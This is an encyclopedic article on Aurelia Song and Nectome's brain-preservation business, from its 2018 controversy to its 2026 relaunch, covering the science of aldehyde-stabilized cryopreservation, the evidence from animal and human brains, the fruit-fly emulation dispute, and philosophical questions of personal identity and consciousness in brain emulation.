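# Aurelia Song (formerly Robert McIntyre), Nectome and the prospect of digital minds

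## Nectome from the 2018 controversy to its 2026 relaunch

Nectome is an American company that preserves the brains of people who have died, in the hope that someone will later be able to restore them. Aurelia Song, who published and spoke as Robert McIntyre until about 2023, founded it with Michael McCanna, a former roommate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The company became widely known in March 2018, when its website offered to "back up" people's minds, and within weeks it lost its scientific partner at MIT. It then had no service to sell for eight years, until it relaunched in March 2026 with a price list.

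Brain preservation means fixing a brain's structure after death so that the information in it lasts. Nectome's name comes from the connectome, the complete map of a brain's neurons and the synapses that connect them. In a talk, *Nectome and aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation*, Song said a human brain has about 86 billion neurons and roughly a quadrillion synapses. Whole brain emulation, or uploading, would go further by creating a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Song explained the idea through the 6502, an early computer chip. Enthusiasts photographed the transistors of a dead 6502, worked out the circuit from the pictures and simulated it, and software written for the original chip ran on the simulation. Song said that doing the same for a human brain was "merely a difference of scale", a claim most of Nectome's scientific critics dispute.

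Song came to brain preservation from artificial intelligence. She studied at MIT under Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, and wrote a master's thesis about simulated robots that had skin and joints and could recognise each other. While working on it, she came across a prize for the first team to preserve a mammal's connectome, offered by the Brain Preservation Foundation, a nonprofit led by the neuroscientist Ken Hayworth. She volunteered for the foundation, then persuaded 21st Century Medicine, a Californian company that researches the cold storage of organs, to take her on.

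Accounts differ on when Song first emailed 21st Century Medicine and when Nectome was founded. *After ghoulish allegations, a brain-preservation company seeks redemption* (Begley, 2019) gives early 2014 and 2015, while *Nectome: All That I Know* (Harms, 2026) gives 2015 and about 2016. Begley's date for the email fits better, since Song and the cryobiologist Greg Fahy published their method, aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation (ASC), in 2015. A chemical fixative locks the tissue in place, and an antifreeze then protects it from ice in cold storage. The method won the Brain Preservation Foundation's prizes for a rabbit brain in 2016 and a pig brain in 2018.

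### The pitch and the backlash

Nectome's founders launched their website on March 1, 2018, according to Upworthy Science's *The Dangers of Hype*. They were about to present the company to investors at the "demo days" of Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley programme that invested $120,000 in each start-up it accepted and gave three months of coaching. The website carried the line "What if we told you we could back up your mind?"

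On March 13, the day the foundation announced the pig-brain prize, MIT Technology Review broke the story in *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is "100 percent fatal"*. The quoted phrase was Song's. Nectome then planned to begin the procedure on terminally ill people while they were alive and under general anaesthesia. Its founders had consulted lawyers who knew California's assisted-dying law, and they believed the service would be legal. In February, they had rehearsed the procedure on the body of an elderly woman they had obtained in Portland, Oregon, and had begun preserving her brain two and a half hours after her death. Song called the brain one of the best preserved ever, though the delay had damaged it. She told the magazine that the company wanted to try the procedure soon on someone planning an assisted death.

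Harms complains that Nectome was never "pitching a mind-uploading service", since it proposed only to preserve the brain and leave the rest to others. That is true of the procedure but generous to the marketing. Besides the line about backing up minds, Nectome suggested on its website, in a passage Gizmodo quoted, that "within the century it could become feasible to digitize your preserved brain". Song also told MIT Technology Review that "product-market fit is people believing that it works". The founders seem to have sensed the problem, because before the demo days they softened a slogan from "We archive your mind" to "Committed to the goal of archiving your mind".

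Neuroscientists objected on several grounds. Sam Gershman of Harvard told Live Science that nobody could reconstruct all of a person's memories from the connections between neurons alone. Jens Foell of Florida State University pointed to proteins inside the cells, some of them short-lived, that also govern when a neuron fires. Gershman's objection is weaker against a preserved brain than against a bare wiring diagram, because the brain also holds molecules. Song replied that the connectome was a "vital first step" and not all that a reconstruction would need. Foell's objection is harder to answer because it depends on which molecules survive. Sebastian Seung, a connectome researcher at Princeton who had helped judge the prize, defended the company more narrowly, arguing that success might be unlikely but that the critics could not know for certain that the method lost what mattered.

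Other objections were ethical. The BBC's *Brain back-up firm Nectome loses link to MIT* repeated remarks by Sten Linnarsson of the Karolinska Institute in Sweden, who called the company's founding proposition "just false" and feared that people might kill themselves to donate their brains. Michael Hendricks of McGill University thought it "comically arrogant" to leave future generations a stock of brains to look after. Even Hayworth, who said he would probably choose the method himself if terminally ill, worried that Nectome could appear to be enticing people into suicide. He told MIT Technology Review that the company may already have crossed a line by asking for money to join a waiting list.

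### MIT withdraws

MIT had a limited tie to Nectome through a subcontract on the company's small-business grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health. Press reports of the grant's size ranged from $870,000 to $960,000, and about a third of the money went to Edward Boyden's laboratory at MIT. Boyden's group had invented expansion microscopy, which swells brain tissue to make fine detail easier to see, and wanted to combine it with Nectome's chemistry to study circuits in mouse brains. In early April 2018 the MIT Media Lab announced that MIT would end the subcontract, citing the scientific premises of Nectome's commercial plans and "certain public statements" by the company. It added that Boyden had no personal stake in Nectome, financial or otherwise.

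The Media Lab gave two scientific reasons. First, nobody knows exactly which kinds of biomolecules carry memories and the rest of a mind, so nobody can say whether a given preservation method keeps enough of them. Second, nobody can measure or create consciousness, so nobody could tell whether even a very accurate brain simulation was conscious, or what it would "feel" like. Neither reason shows that ASC fails. The Media Lab called the first problem "a very interesting basic science question" and left open that someone might one day simulate a brain from a detailed enough molecular map, though with no guarantee.

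Aschwin de Wolf, the editor of *Cryonics* magazine, told Gizmodo that this was a stricter standard than medicine applies elsewhere. Surgeons sometimes cool a patient and stop the circulation for up to an hour without requiring a full molecular theory of memory. But those patients wake up and can be asked what they remember. No one has ever woken from chemical fixation, so judging whether a preserved brain retains its memories has to depend on theory instead of the patient's testimony.

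Three weeks after talking of a trial on a dying person in the near future, Song told Live Science that applying the method now "would be irresponsible", and that the company had never given embalming fluid to a living animal or human and did not plan to. The claim about animals is a little hard to reconcile with her talk, in which she said that an animal undergoing ASC is alive until the fixative goes in. However, the rabbit work she was describing took place at 21st Century Medicine, not Nectome. The phrase about backing up minds disappeared from the website. Hayworth thought MIT's decision was reasonable given the press coverage, and that Nectome was "playing by the rules", since it had preserved no customers and promised no one a service.

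### Sam Altman's deposit

The best-known person in the 2018 story was Sam Altman, then president of Y Combinator and now chief executive of OpenAI, though little is recorded about his involvement. Nectome had invited people to join a waiting list with a fully refundable $10,000 deposit, and Altman was one of about 25 who had done so by March 2018. He told MIT Technology Review that he was pretty sure minds would be digitised in his lifetime, and said, "I assume my brain will be uploaded to the cloud."

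Later accounts have overstated the deposits. Grace Donnelly's *Nectome Wants to Preserve Your Brain for Decades* (2018), published a day after the original article, described the depositors as "25 paying customers", although the service did not exist. In 2026, a commenter on Harms's essay called them donors. Stories circulating in 2026, such as International Business Times UK's *Sam Altman Among 25 People on Waitlist for 'Fatal' Brain Preservation*, trace back to the same 2018 report and are not evidence of any new commitment. Altman also headed the programme that had invested in Nectome, so his refundable $10,000 deposit may have been partly a gesture of support for one of its companies.

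His later interest in brains and computers has focused on living people. His essay "The Merge", from December 2017, is about people growing together with machines, and Merge Labs, a company he later co-founded, works on interfaces between computers and living brains. A person can want such an interface without believing that a copy made from a dead brain would be a continuation of the original person.

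In January 2019 Song told Begley that the people who had paid deposits were 30 "early supporters" of her research, and that no one had promised or even offered them anything. Her account is compatible with the 2018 reporting, which also described the service as not yet for sale, but it omits that Nectome had raised the money through a waiting list modelled on the one Tesla used for its cars. By January 2019 Nectome had three employees and was studying memory in roundworms. It had also asked Anders Sandberg, an Oxford philosopher and computational neuroscientist, to assemble an ethics board.

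### Eight years later

During the Covid pandemic the company shrank to Song alone, after McCanna and Jessica Radley, its first hire, had left. Song moved to Oregon and practised on pigs and on donated human bodies. The difficulty was working fast enough, because once the heart stops, the brain's small blood vessels begin to close, and fluids pumped in afterwards no longer reach every part. In 2021 Song and two assistants needed twenty-two minutes to preserve a pig, Harms reports, and by 2026 they needed about five. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic funder, provided half a million dollars after the AI researcher Andrew Critch independently reviewed the technique. Song also helped found Eon Systems, a company that works on brain emulation, and still advises it.

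In *Less Dead*, Song (2026) announced the new service in March. Preservation now begins only after a doctor or nurse has declared the client legally dead, which changes the part of the 2018 plan that had caused the most alarm. A reply in the discussion of Song's follow-up post, *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*, explained that no legislature has made an exception for preservation, so the team must wait for the declaration and then has much less time to work. Song puts the limit at twelve minutes after death. Nectome therefore takes no emergency cases. Every preservation is scheduled in advance and depends on the client having a lawful assisted death. Hayworth's 2018 worry remains, and Hoodline's *Portland Brain Freezing Startup Plots Leap From Pig To People* (2026) reports ethicists' warnings that pairing assisted dying with a commercial service could test the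 intent of Oregon's law and raise problems of consent.

Nectome now preserves the whole body, not only the brain. Song says the body stays stable at room temperature for months, which leaves time for an open-casket funeral. Nectome then stores it at −32°C. The company is officially "agnostic" about whether revival would involve uploading, biological repair or something else. Clients state their wishes in advance. Someone might rule out uploading, or accept it only after a thousand others have gone through it and liked it. Each client also decides whether Nectome should cremate the body if the company is about to lose custody of it.

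Nectome's tone is more careful than in 2018, but one of its claims is bolder. In *Less Dead*, Song writes that Nectome can already show that its method preserves everything a future revival would require. In 2018, the Media Lab said that nobody could know this of any method, because nobody knew what information was necessary.

### Prices, money and the first clients

The list price of a preservation is $250,000. Until the end of April 2026, buyers could pay $100,000 in advance for a full preservation or $20,000 for a discount card. The card took 10 percent off the price immediately and another 9 percentage points each year, making the preservation free after ten years. A holder who needed preservation after three years would get 37 percent off and owe $157,500. Buyers can transfer or resell both the prepaid preservation and the card. Song says most people want to buy for someone they love.

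Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, visited the company in March and published the fullest outside account of it in April. Harms acknowledges being a long-standing cryonics enthusiast and having bought two of the discount cards, which makes the essay's criticisms more telling than its praise. Radley, who had returned in 2025, was now chief executive, and Song was chief technology officer. They were the only members of the board, and Song was its president. Nobody on the staff had a background in business management, marketing, law or finance.

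Harms's best guess was that Nectome had about $750,000 in the bank at the start of 2026 and was spending $1 million to $1.2 million a year, so its money would last seven to nine months without new income. A group of Chicago investors had recently backed out of a funding round. Harms suspected that lack of money was why Nectome had started selling before it had a preservation centre, a storage site or the separate nonprofit that is supposed to look after the bodies. Song said she had started selling because she was tired of turning people away.

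Harms also estimated how many clients Nectome would need to cover fixed costs of $1.85 million a year. If each preservation costs about $50,000 and another $30,000 goes into a storage fund, the list price leaves $170,000 per client, and the company would need about eleven clients a year. The early price of $100,000 leaves only $20,000 per client, and it would need more than ninety. But Song said that preserving two dogs a month would keep the company viable. At the roughly $50,000 Nectome quotes for a pet, that would bring in $1.2 million a year, about what Harms thinks the company spends, not counting the cost of the preservations themselves. Song has also written that Nectome could reach thousands of preservations a year within a few years. Harms put the chance that this is wildly over-optimistic at 94 percent.

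The larger uncertainty is practical, since Nectome had never carried out its full procedure on a client. The pigs were young and healthy and died quickly, whereas clients will be ill, often old, and may have diseased blood vessels. Harms saw a 45 percent chance that getting the chemicals to every part of the brain, known as full perfusion, would prove impossible in at least a quarter of cases. Harms also saw a 75 percent chance that Nectome would lose significant parts of many early clients while it learned. Song did not seem to Harms to have a good answer when asked about this. By then Sparks Brain Preservation, a competitor in Salem, had preserved 21 people with a related method, for $36,000 to $59,000 each. It acknowledges that it cannot yet reliably preserve the connections across an entire human brain.

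Nectome's first commercial sale was the preservation of a dog, which the team was preparing for when Harms visited. The company was also working with one probable human client in poor health and looking for a house near Portland to turn into its first centre. In May 2026 Hoodline reported that the company was still preparing to preserve its first people and planned to invite terminally ill volunteers to Oregon within months.

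## What the method preserves and how far that is from a running mind

Song's claim that Nectome already preserves everything a revival would need depends on what she means by "preserve". She explained this in a talk that the blogger JohnGreer (2021) summarized in *Notes on Robert McIntyre’s Brain Preservation Talk at the Long Now Foundation*. A process preserves information if things that differed before it still differ afterwards. Mathematicians call such a process injective. Suppose two brains are alike except that one holds the memory of a certain phone number. The memory is lost if preservation makes the brains identical, but if they still differ on that point, it is still there, even if nobody alive can find it.

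Song said that she cannot read Chinese but could preserve a Chinese book. She also uses the example of DNA. In 1975, before anyone had cloned a mammal and decades before the first human genome was sequenced, Kurt Benirschke started the San Diego Frozen Zoo, which stores cells from endangered species in liquid nitrogen. In *Does preservation make sense before we know how to revive*, Song argues that neuroscience is now where genetics was then, with enough knowledge to preserve but not enough to do much with the result. The comparison shows that people can learn to read something long after storing it. It is less useful for showing that a particular method works. Benirschke had good reason to think that cells could survive the cold, because biologists had successfully frozen sperm in 1949, but Nectome has no comparable check.

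JohnGreer objected that an encrypted text counts as preserved under this definition even if nobody can ever decrypt it, and that information nobody can ever read is not preserved in any useful sense. Song accepts that no physical process truly destroys information, and a member of Nectome's staff, replying to a commenter on the essay by Harms, granted that this is true even of cremation. Taken alone, the definition would therefore count cremation as preservation. In *Less Dead*, Song adds that what matters is how accessible the information is and whether it is still in the body. This answers the objection, but it means that preservation is no longer wholly separate from reading, since "accessible" depends on what future technology can do.

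Song and Hayworth use a test that people can apply today. They ask whether a brain is "connectomically traceable", meaning that someone could use three-dimensional images to follow each synapse back to the neurons it joins.

### How the method works

Cryonics organisations have long relied on cold, which slows chemical reactions. As a rule of thumb, reaction rates halve with every drop of 10°C, according to Song and Dever's *Brain Freeze*. Water in the tissue would form damaging ice crystals, so the organisations first pump in a cryoprotectant, a kind of antifreeze. But cryoprotectant draws out water, shrinking the brain until its fine structure is hard to make out.

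How much this shrinkage destroys is still in dispute. An abstract reposted by Lifeboat Foundation, a futurist nonprofit, describes rabbit brains with no visible ice damage but enough shrinkage to obscure their anatomy. In samples of human cortex treated the same way, most cells and synapses were intact, and partly diluting the cryoprotectant restored the cells' normal shape, so some of the damage may be reversible distortion. However, *Structural brain preservation*, a 2024 review, describes cryoprotectant alone as unproven at this level of detail in whole mammalian brains, and ASC as the only technique shown to preserve a mammal's connectome.

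ASC fixes the tissue before the cryoprotectant can distort it. Pumps wash out the blood and send in glutaraldehyde, a small molecule that bonds proteins together. It enters cells within seconds and turns their contents into a gel in under two minutes. The tissue is then stable enough for the team to add cryoprotectant over hours. An extra step opens the blood-brain barrier, the tight lining of the brain's vessels that would otherwise keep the cryoprotectant out. For the prize brains, Song then cooled the tissue until it became a glass. Nectome's current storage temperature of −32°C is too warm for that. Harms notes that it avoids the cracks that deeper cooling can cause, while the cryoprotectant stops ice from forming.

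Fixation kills every cell. João Pedro de Magalhães of the University of Birmingham described it to New Scientist as preserving structure "without expectation of biological viability". Supporters use a different standard, information-theoretic death, which occurs only when the information that made up the person is lost. Fight Aging!'s *Large Mammal Brain Preservation Prize Won Using a Method of Vitrifixation* describes fixation as death by today's standards but not necessarily by that one. Other researchers are trying to keep tissue alive. According to Future Timeline's *Brain cryopreservation takes a notable step forward* (2026), one team reported in February 2025 that it had restored electrical activity in frozen mouse brain tissue, though only in small samples.

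Fixative can protect only the tissue it reaches, and delay makes the tissue harder to reach. When blood stops flowing, the cells lining the capillaries swell, and trapped blood cells and clots block the narrowed passages. *Overcoming Perfusion Impairment in the Ischemic Brain* (2026), a review of the problem, adds that the tissue around the vessels swells, the cells wrapped around them contract, and the vessel walls eventually break down. Blood thinners, higher pressure and other remedies may help, but each can harm the tissue.

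### The evidence from animals

Song and Fahy's 2015 paper in *Cryobiology* showed that ASC worked in the laboratory. Song took nine months to develop it on rabbits, but only a day to adapt it to pigs.

In *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*, Song describes the foundation's check as stricter than the journal's peer review. The rules required a traceable brain that would very likely last at least 100 years. Hayworth watched for three days while Song preserved, vitrified, rewarmed and processed a rabbit and a pig, and he sealed the samples with tamper-proof stickers whenever he was not watching them. He then cut and imaged them himself, using an electron microscope that recorded points 8 or 16 nanometres apart. A synapse is typically about 100 nanometres wide. Nobody can image an entire mammal brain this way, so Hayworth chose samples at random from different regions,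 and he and Seung traced neurons through them. The foundation published all the data. Random sampling would probably catch a large failure but could miss a small one. Both animals were alive under anaesthesia when the procedure began.

In a March 2026 preprint, Nectome's team addressed the problem of starting preservation after death. The abstract, available in Lifeboat Foundation's *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain*, describes traceable whole pig brains and a "perfusability window" of about 14 minutes after the heart stops, within which the team must begin washing out the blood. According to the New Scientist article shared by Clark (2026) in *Huge leap for brain preservation*, early attempts that began perfusion around 18 minutes after death left clear cellular damage. When the team cut the delay to just under 14 minutes, neurons and synapses were in excellent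 condition.

The evidence for the exact limit is thin. A commenter on *Less Dead* who had read the preprint counted five pigs and said the first two failed because of misplaced cannulas, the tubes that carry the fluid. If so, those failures provide little evidence about the effect of delay. New Scientist reported that the samples came from the brain's outermost layer. Harms notes that the first vessels to block are small arteries with no backup route, which feed wide areas of cortex and white matter, so a well-preserved surface sample does not rule out gaps deeper down. The team's light-microscope images cover larger areas, but in less detail.

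Song's usual limit of twelve minutes is compatible with the preprint's fourteen. She and her colleagues arrived at twelve through experiments on rats, and she treats it as the latest safe time to start. Fourteen is the approximate edge of the window in pigs, and nobody has measured the limit in people. In the discussion of *Less Dead*, Song wrote that at twelve minutes the brain perfuses well, with signs of oxygen shortage that do not prevent tracing, and that at sixteen minutes half of it will not perfuse.

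Critch's review for the Survival and Flourishing Fund was based on a single rat. Song waited five minutes after its heart stopped, to simulate the time surgery would take on a person. She spent nine hours on the procedure while Critch watched, then put half of the brain in storage at −32°C and the other half in an oven at 60°C overnight. Critch used a random number generator to pick four slices from each half and took them to a microscopy laboratory at Berkeley. After consulting neuroscientists, he judged the brain traceable and the two halves almost equally well preserved. This is good evidence that Song can do what she claims with a healthy rat and a short delay, and that fixed tissue is robust.

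The twelve hours at 60°C are weaker evidence about centuries of storage. By the rule of thumb in *Brain Freeze*, they are equivalent to about eight days at 20°C, or ten months at −32°C. Future Timeline reports the team's estimate that key molecular structures might degrade by only 0.1 percent in roughly 6,000 years at about −35°C. Some reactions slow more steeply in the cold than the rule implies, so the estimate could be right, but it is calculated from chemistry, and no experiment has come close to testing it.

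The human results are much worse. Song's best-preserved human brain came from a 46-year-old man who had donated his body, and she began perfusing it about 90 minutes after death. Some regions received no fluid, and Hayworth did not think even the well-perfused tissue was traceable. *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* describes another brain, which doctors removed 20 hours after death and soaked in fixative. Synapses were still visible, but the tissue around them was full of holes. Both delays were far longer than Nectome plans, so neither case shows that a prompt preservation would fail. But the argument that the method would work in people still depends on results from healthy animals.

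A research scientist at Sparks Brain Preservation, Nectome's competitor, raised this gap in the discussion of Harms's essay. In 2018 Hayworth had written that anyone planning to offer ASC should first test the entire procedure on animals or donated human bodies and publish the results for doctors to review. The scientist said that no organisation, including Sparks, had yet met that standard. Sparks concentrates on human brains because it considers the animal question largely settled, and its method does not rely on perfusion alone to deliver the fixative, which could help where vessels are blocked. Sparks stands to benefit from the comparison, but its emphasis on human tissue seems right. *Evaluating ultrastructural preservation quality in banked brain tissue* (Garrood, Keberle and colleagues, 2025) notes that imperfect preservation is common in brain banks and makes electron microscope images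 hard to interpret.

### From preserved structure to preserved memory

Well-preserved synapses matter to a client only if they hold the client's memories. Song argues that the brain's electrical activity can stop without erasing long-term memory, so the memory must be stored in lasting physical structures. Synapses are the structures that change with learning, and fixation holds them and nearly all their molecules in place. If all of this is true, fixation preserves memory.

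There is strong evidence that memories survive when the brain's electrical activity becomes undetectable. In the operations that de Wolf cited in 2018, surgeons cool patients to between 14 and 20°C, and the brain's activity falls too low for a standard recording to detect. In *Why do I believe preserving structure is enough*, Song cites Stecker and colleagues, who examined 109 such patients immediately afterwards and found 75 percent aware, oriented and neurologically normal. Percy and colleagues interviewed patients in demanding professions, along with their relatives, and found that the patients' abilities had held up very well. Interviews can miss subtle losses, but they would reveal the loss of a lifetime's memories.

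Very recent memories are an exception. Anna Bågenholm, a Swedish radiologist, recovered almost completely after falling into a frozen lake and going two and a half hours without a heartbeat, but she lost some short-term memory. In her Long Now talk, Song said a memory takes about two hours to become a structural change, so a preserved person would probably lose the memory of their last hours of life.

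Most neuroscientists would broadly accept the claim about synapses. Song quotes twenty papers and textbooks that treat synaptic change as the basis of learning. She also cites experiments in which synapses doubled or halved in size during learning, and one by Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues that erased a specific memory by resetting only the synapses that had changed as it formed. These results show that synapses are essential to memory, but not that their size and position are enough to reconstruct a memory, which is why the molecules inside them matter.

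MIT's doubt in 2018 was about those molecules, because nobody knows exactly which ones carry memory. Song answers that if fixation keeps almost all of them, nobody needs to know which ones do. She cites Wilhelm and colleagues, who used antibodies to locate 62 kinds of protein in fixed synapses. She also cites Ostasiewicz and colleagues, who found no measurable difference in protein content between fresh-frozen rat tissue and tissue that had been fixed, dried and embedded in wax. They found that phosphate and sugar groups attached to the proteins survived too, which matters because cells use such groups to switch proteins on and off.

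This is a better reply than Song gave in 2018, but it leaves gaps. A synapse contains 1,000 to 2,000 kinds of protein, so 62 is a small sample. Ostasiewicz and colleagues measured how much protein remained, not whether each molecule was still in its original place. Song also argued in her talk that glutaraldehyde is unlikely to destroy a memory trace tough enough to survive seizures. But a seizure disrupts electrical signals, while glutaraldehyde bonds proteins together, so a trace could survive one and not the other. Fixation probably keeps most of what long-term memory depends on, but no one has yet shown that it keeps what Song calls "all the information needed for revival".

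Researchers can test this without reviving anyone. In the Long Now talk, Song described work on roundworms, which can remember that their surroundings were shaken. Her team hoped to find the physical change this memory leaves, preserve a worm, and show that the change was still there. If researchers could then tell trained worms from untrained ones by their preserved tissue alone, that would show that a memory can meet her definition of preservation.

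### From a preserved brain to a running copy

To make a working copy of a preserved brain, someone would have to scan it, trace its wiring and work out how each cell behaves. Song puts the volume of the brain's grey and white matter at about 1.15 litres. Scanning that at Hayworth's finer resolution of 8 nanometres would record roughly two billion trillion points, or two billion terabytes at one byte per point. Hayworth's microscope also mills the tissue away as it scans, so nobody could repeat a bad scan.

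Tracing is also slow. Hundreds of scientists, with AI tools and volunteer proofreaders, took six years to map a fruit fly's brain, which is the size of a poppy seed. The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, a collection of interviews at MIT, estimates that mapping a mouse's brain will take another 10 to 15 years.

A finished map still leaves out how the cells work. Scientists have the complete wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans* but have not managed to reproduce its brain activity in a computer. Davy Deng, a doctoral student in Boyden's laboratory, concludes that a wiring diagram alone does not hold enough information, and wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal's activity as it behaves.

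For a preserved person, only part of that is possible. Researchers can already label many proteins in fixed tissue, so they may be able to recover chemical signatures. But nobody can record activity from a dead brain. Engineers would have to learn from living brains how structure predicts behaviour and apply those rules to the preserved one. Ila Fiete, a neuroscientist at MIT, sees some promise in early studies that combine known wiring with machine learning to infer what individual neurons do. Fiete says the challenge is to do this for a whole brain when nobody knows what most of its circuits do. Jeffrey Brown, also in Boyden's laboratory, says researchers have not even agreed on how much detail is "good enough".

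### The fruit fly dispute

The most publicised attempt so far involves a fruit fly. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a computer model of the fly's brain, built from its connectome, in *Nature*. The model uses "leaky integrate-and-fire" neurons, a simple type that adds up incoming signals, gradually loses charge and fires when the total passes a threshold. Shiu later joined Eon Systems, the emulation company that Song helped found and still advises. In March 2026 Eon connected the model to a simulated body in a simulated world and presented the result as an upload of a fly.

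Hayworth objected publicly, and commenters on *Less Dead* who had read his criticism agreed that the announcement was misleading. The main problem was that the body's walking and grooming movements came from NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation from a Swiss university. One commenter pointed out that the simulated fly can walk with no brain model attached. Eon's website nevertheless advertised "No hand-coded behaviors". Another commenter called that "basically false" but thought Eon's more detailed blog post and the 2024 paper were fair.

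Song replied that Hayworth had been a little harsh and was judging a one-line social media post as if it were a scientific paper, but she conceded most of his criticism. She called the fly a "partial upload" and said that Eon's software reads a rough direction of movement from the brain and then "puppets" the body in that direction. "Partial upload" is generous for a simplified brain that steers a body with ready-made movements, although information also flows back to the brain, since what the simulated fly sees changes as it turns.

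Song takes the work as weak evidence that brains will be fairly easy to simulate, and that much of the necessary detail can be inferred from the shape of the connectome. She says that if such a simple model had produced nothing like animal behaviour, she would have leaned slightly towards thinking that hidden chemistry matters. Her inference is reasonable for Shiu's original model, but Eon's video adds little evidence for it, because the most lifelike movements did not come from the connectome.

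The demonstration also did not involve memory, which is what Nectome's clients most want to keep. As a better test, one of the commenters proposed teaching a living fly one of the most sophisticated behaviours it can learn, uploading that fly, and seeing whether the copy behaves the same way.

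## Whether an emulation would be the same person, and what it would be owed

If someone ran that test on a human being, and the copy greeted its family and told the old stories and jokes, the family would still not know whether it felt anything or whether it was the person they had lost. These questions are separate, because an emulation might be conscious but still be somebody else, as an identical twin is. What others owe the copy is a further question, because a being can have moral status whoever it is, meaning that its interests count for their own sake. Legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties in law, depends on legislatures and courts as well as on philosophy.

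### Song's argument about copies

In a Digital Trends interview, *Meet the man on a controversial mission*, Song grants that a newly made copy did not live through the person's life. But she argues that every choice a person makes affects the brain, and the copy takes its structure from that brain. If the life had gone differently, the copy would be different too, and in that sense she calls it "absolutely continuous with the person".

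Song compares the copy to a picture repainted by a robot that repeats the original artist's brush strokes. If the artist had made one different movement, the robot would have to make it too, so it is as if the artist were controlling the robot from beyond the grave. People still prefer the original because they value authenticity. She calls authenticity a "collective fiction" and asks whether valuing it serves them well.

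The dependence she describes is real, but it is not enough to make an emulation the same person. A photograph would also have shown a frown if the sitter had frowned, yet nobody thinks the sitter lives on in it. Unlike a photograph, a successful emulation would have a working mind with the dead person's memories and character. Song therefore also needs the premise that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, which is the overlapping chain of memories, character and intentions that links a person at one time to a person at another. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Overcoming Objections to Brain Preservation* calls a similar view "patternism".

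The comparison with a painting also leaves out the point of view of the person being copied. A perfect copy of a painting may serve its viewers as well as the original, and a copied grandmother might likewise comfort her family. But a grandmother deciding whether to be preserved wants to know whether she will experience anything herself.

Some of a person's continuity may lie outside the brain. In the discussion of *Less Dead*, Song describes a couple married for fifty years. One always forgets a name when telling a certain story, and the other always supplies it. If only one reaches the future, part of the memory is lost, which she compares to encrypting a hard drive and throwing away the key. She proposes preserving whole communities. The loss is real, but any widow suffers it too and remains the same person.

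### Parfit's teletransporter

The British philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known defence of the premise Song needs in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a machine on Earth that destroys a traveller's body while recording the state of every cell, then radios the data to Mars. A second machine there builds an exact replica out of new matter. The replica remembers stepping into the scanner and thinks the trip went well. In another version, the scanner leaves the traveller alive on Earth but damages their heart, so that they will die within days while the replica lives on. Many people find this version much less comforting, although the replica is the same in both.

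Parfit also imagined surgeons dividing a man's brain and transplanting each half into the body of one of his identical brothers. Both patients wake up with his memories and character. They cannot both be him, because they are two people, and neither has a better claim than the other. Yet if only one half had survived, most people would say that he had lived. Parfit asked how a double success could count as a failure. He concluded that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, not identity, and that one person can be psychologically continuous with two later people.

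JohnGreer disagrees, writing that even a perfect upload would not be "me" and that he would refuse the teletransporter for the same reason. When he and Song discussed this in 2022, he pointed out that if someone pricked his copy's hand, the copy would feel it and he would not. Song would use the teletransporter; she cares that her memories survive and that the process that makes up her mind is running somewhere.

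The pinprick shows that two copies alive at the same time are two subjects, which Parfit would accept. It shows less once the original is dead, because no one is left who doesn't feel the pin. To explain why the original has died rather than moved, Greer needs something that the first brain had and the copy lacks. It can't be continuous brain activity, since the surgical patients described in *Why do I believe preserving structure is enough* wake up as themselves after their brains have gone electrically silent. It could be the brain itself. Those patients wake up with the brain they had before, so their recovery fits both the view that a person is a pattern and the view that a person is a particular organ.

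Someone who takes Greer's side could therefore reasonably choose preservation and refuse uploading, hoping that doctors will one day repair the original brain. They might have to wait much longer than they would for uploading. Borys Wróbel, Nectome's chief scientist, wrote in the discussion of *Less Dead* that the fixative's chemical bonds are reversible in principle, but that reviving fixed cells would probably take something like nanotechnology.

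In a 2020 survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, psychological views of identity were the most popular. Yet just over half of those who answered said that replacing a brain with a digital emulation would be death, while a little over a quarter called it survival.

Hayworth thinks such doubts could lead to deaths. *Killed by Bad Philosophy*, his essay, tells of a man who forgoes an operation and dies of a burst aneurysm. His wife later reads that a dozen patients are living normal lives after the same procedure. Their recovery shows that people can survive the operation, but an upload's good health would not show that the original person had survived, because a copy with that person's memories would sincerely report having survived either way. The same problem weakens Nectome's option of waiting for a thousand satisfied uploads. Their reports could show that life as an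 upload is pleasant, but would give someone like Greer no evidence about whether the original people had survived.

### Two emulations from one scan

Suppose a woman called Ruth dies, and a century later a company starts two emulations, A and B, from a single scan of her brain. Each remembers saying goodbye to Ruth's daughter. Their minds are identical at first, but A wakes in a simulated garden and B in a simulated hospital ward, so within an hour they have different memories.

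A can be in pain while B is not, so they are two people, and they cannot both be identical to Ruth. The company could call A the real Ruth because it started her a minute earlier, but then Ruth's survival would depend on a technician's timing. It could also consistently say that neither is Ruth, but anyone who thinks A would have been Ruth without B must then explain how starting B prevented that, when it changed nothing inside A.

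Parfit would say that both have the relation to Ruth that matters, and that asking which one is really her is a mistake. This might comfort Ruth, but it does not settle who gets her money, which of them her daughter should call her mother, or when the company may delete one. If the company stops B after a second, very little is lost. After ten years, B has friends and memories of her own, and stopping her looks like killing her, even though A is still alive. Suppose Ruth had signed a form allowing the company to delete spare copies. A and B would both remember signing it, but Ruth may have pictured herself as the one who would be kept.

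### Whether an emulation would be conscious

Functionalists believe that a mind depends on how its parts are organised and interact, not on what they are made of, so they expect a faithful emulation to be conscious. Chalmers supports this by imagining surgeons who replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did, so the person's behaviour never changes. If consciousness faded gradually, the person would keep insisting that nothing was wrong as they lost it. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron would have ended it. Chalmers finds both outcomes hard to believe and concludes that the consciousness would remain.

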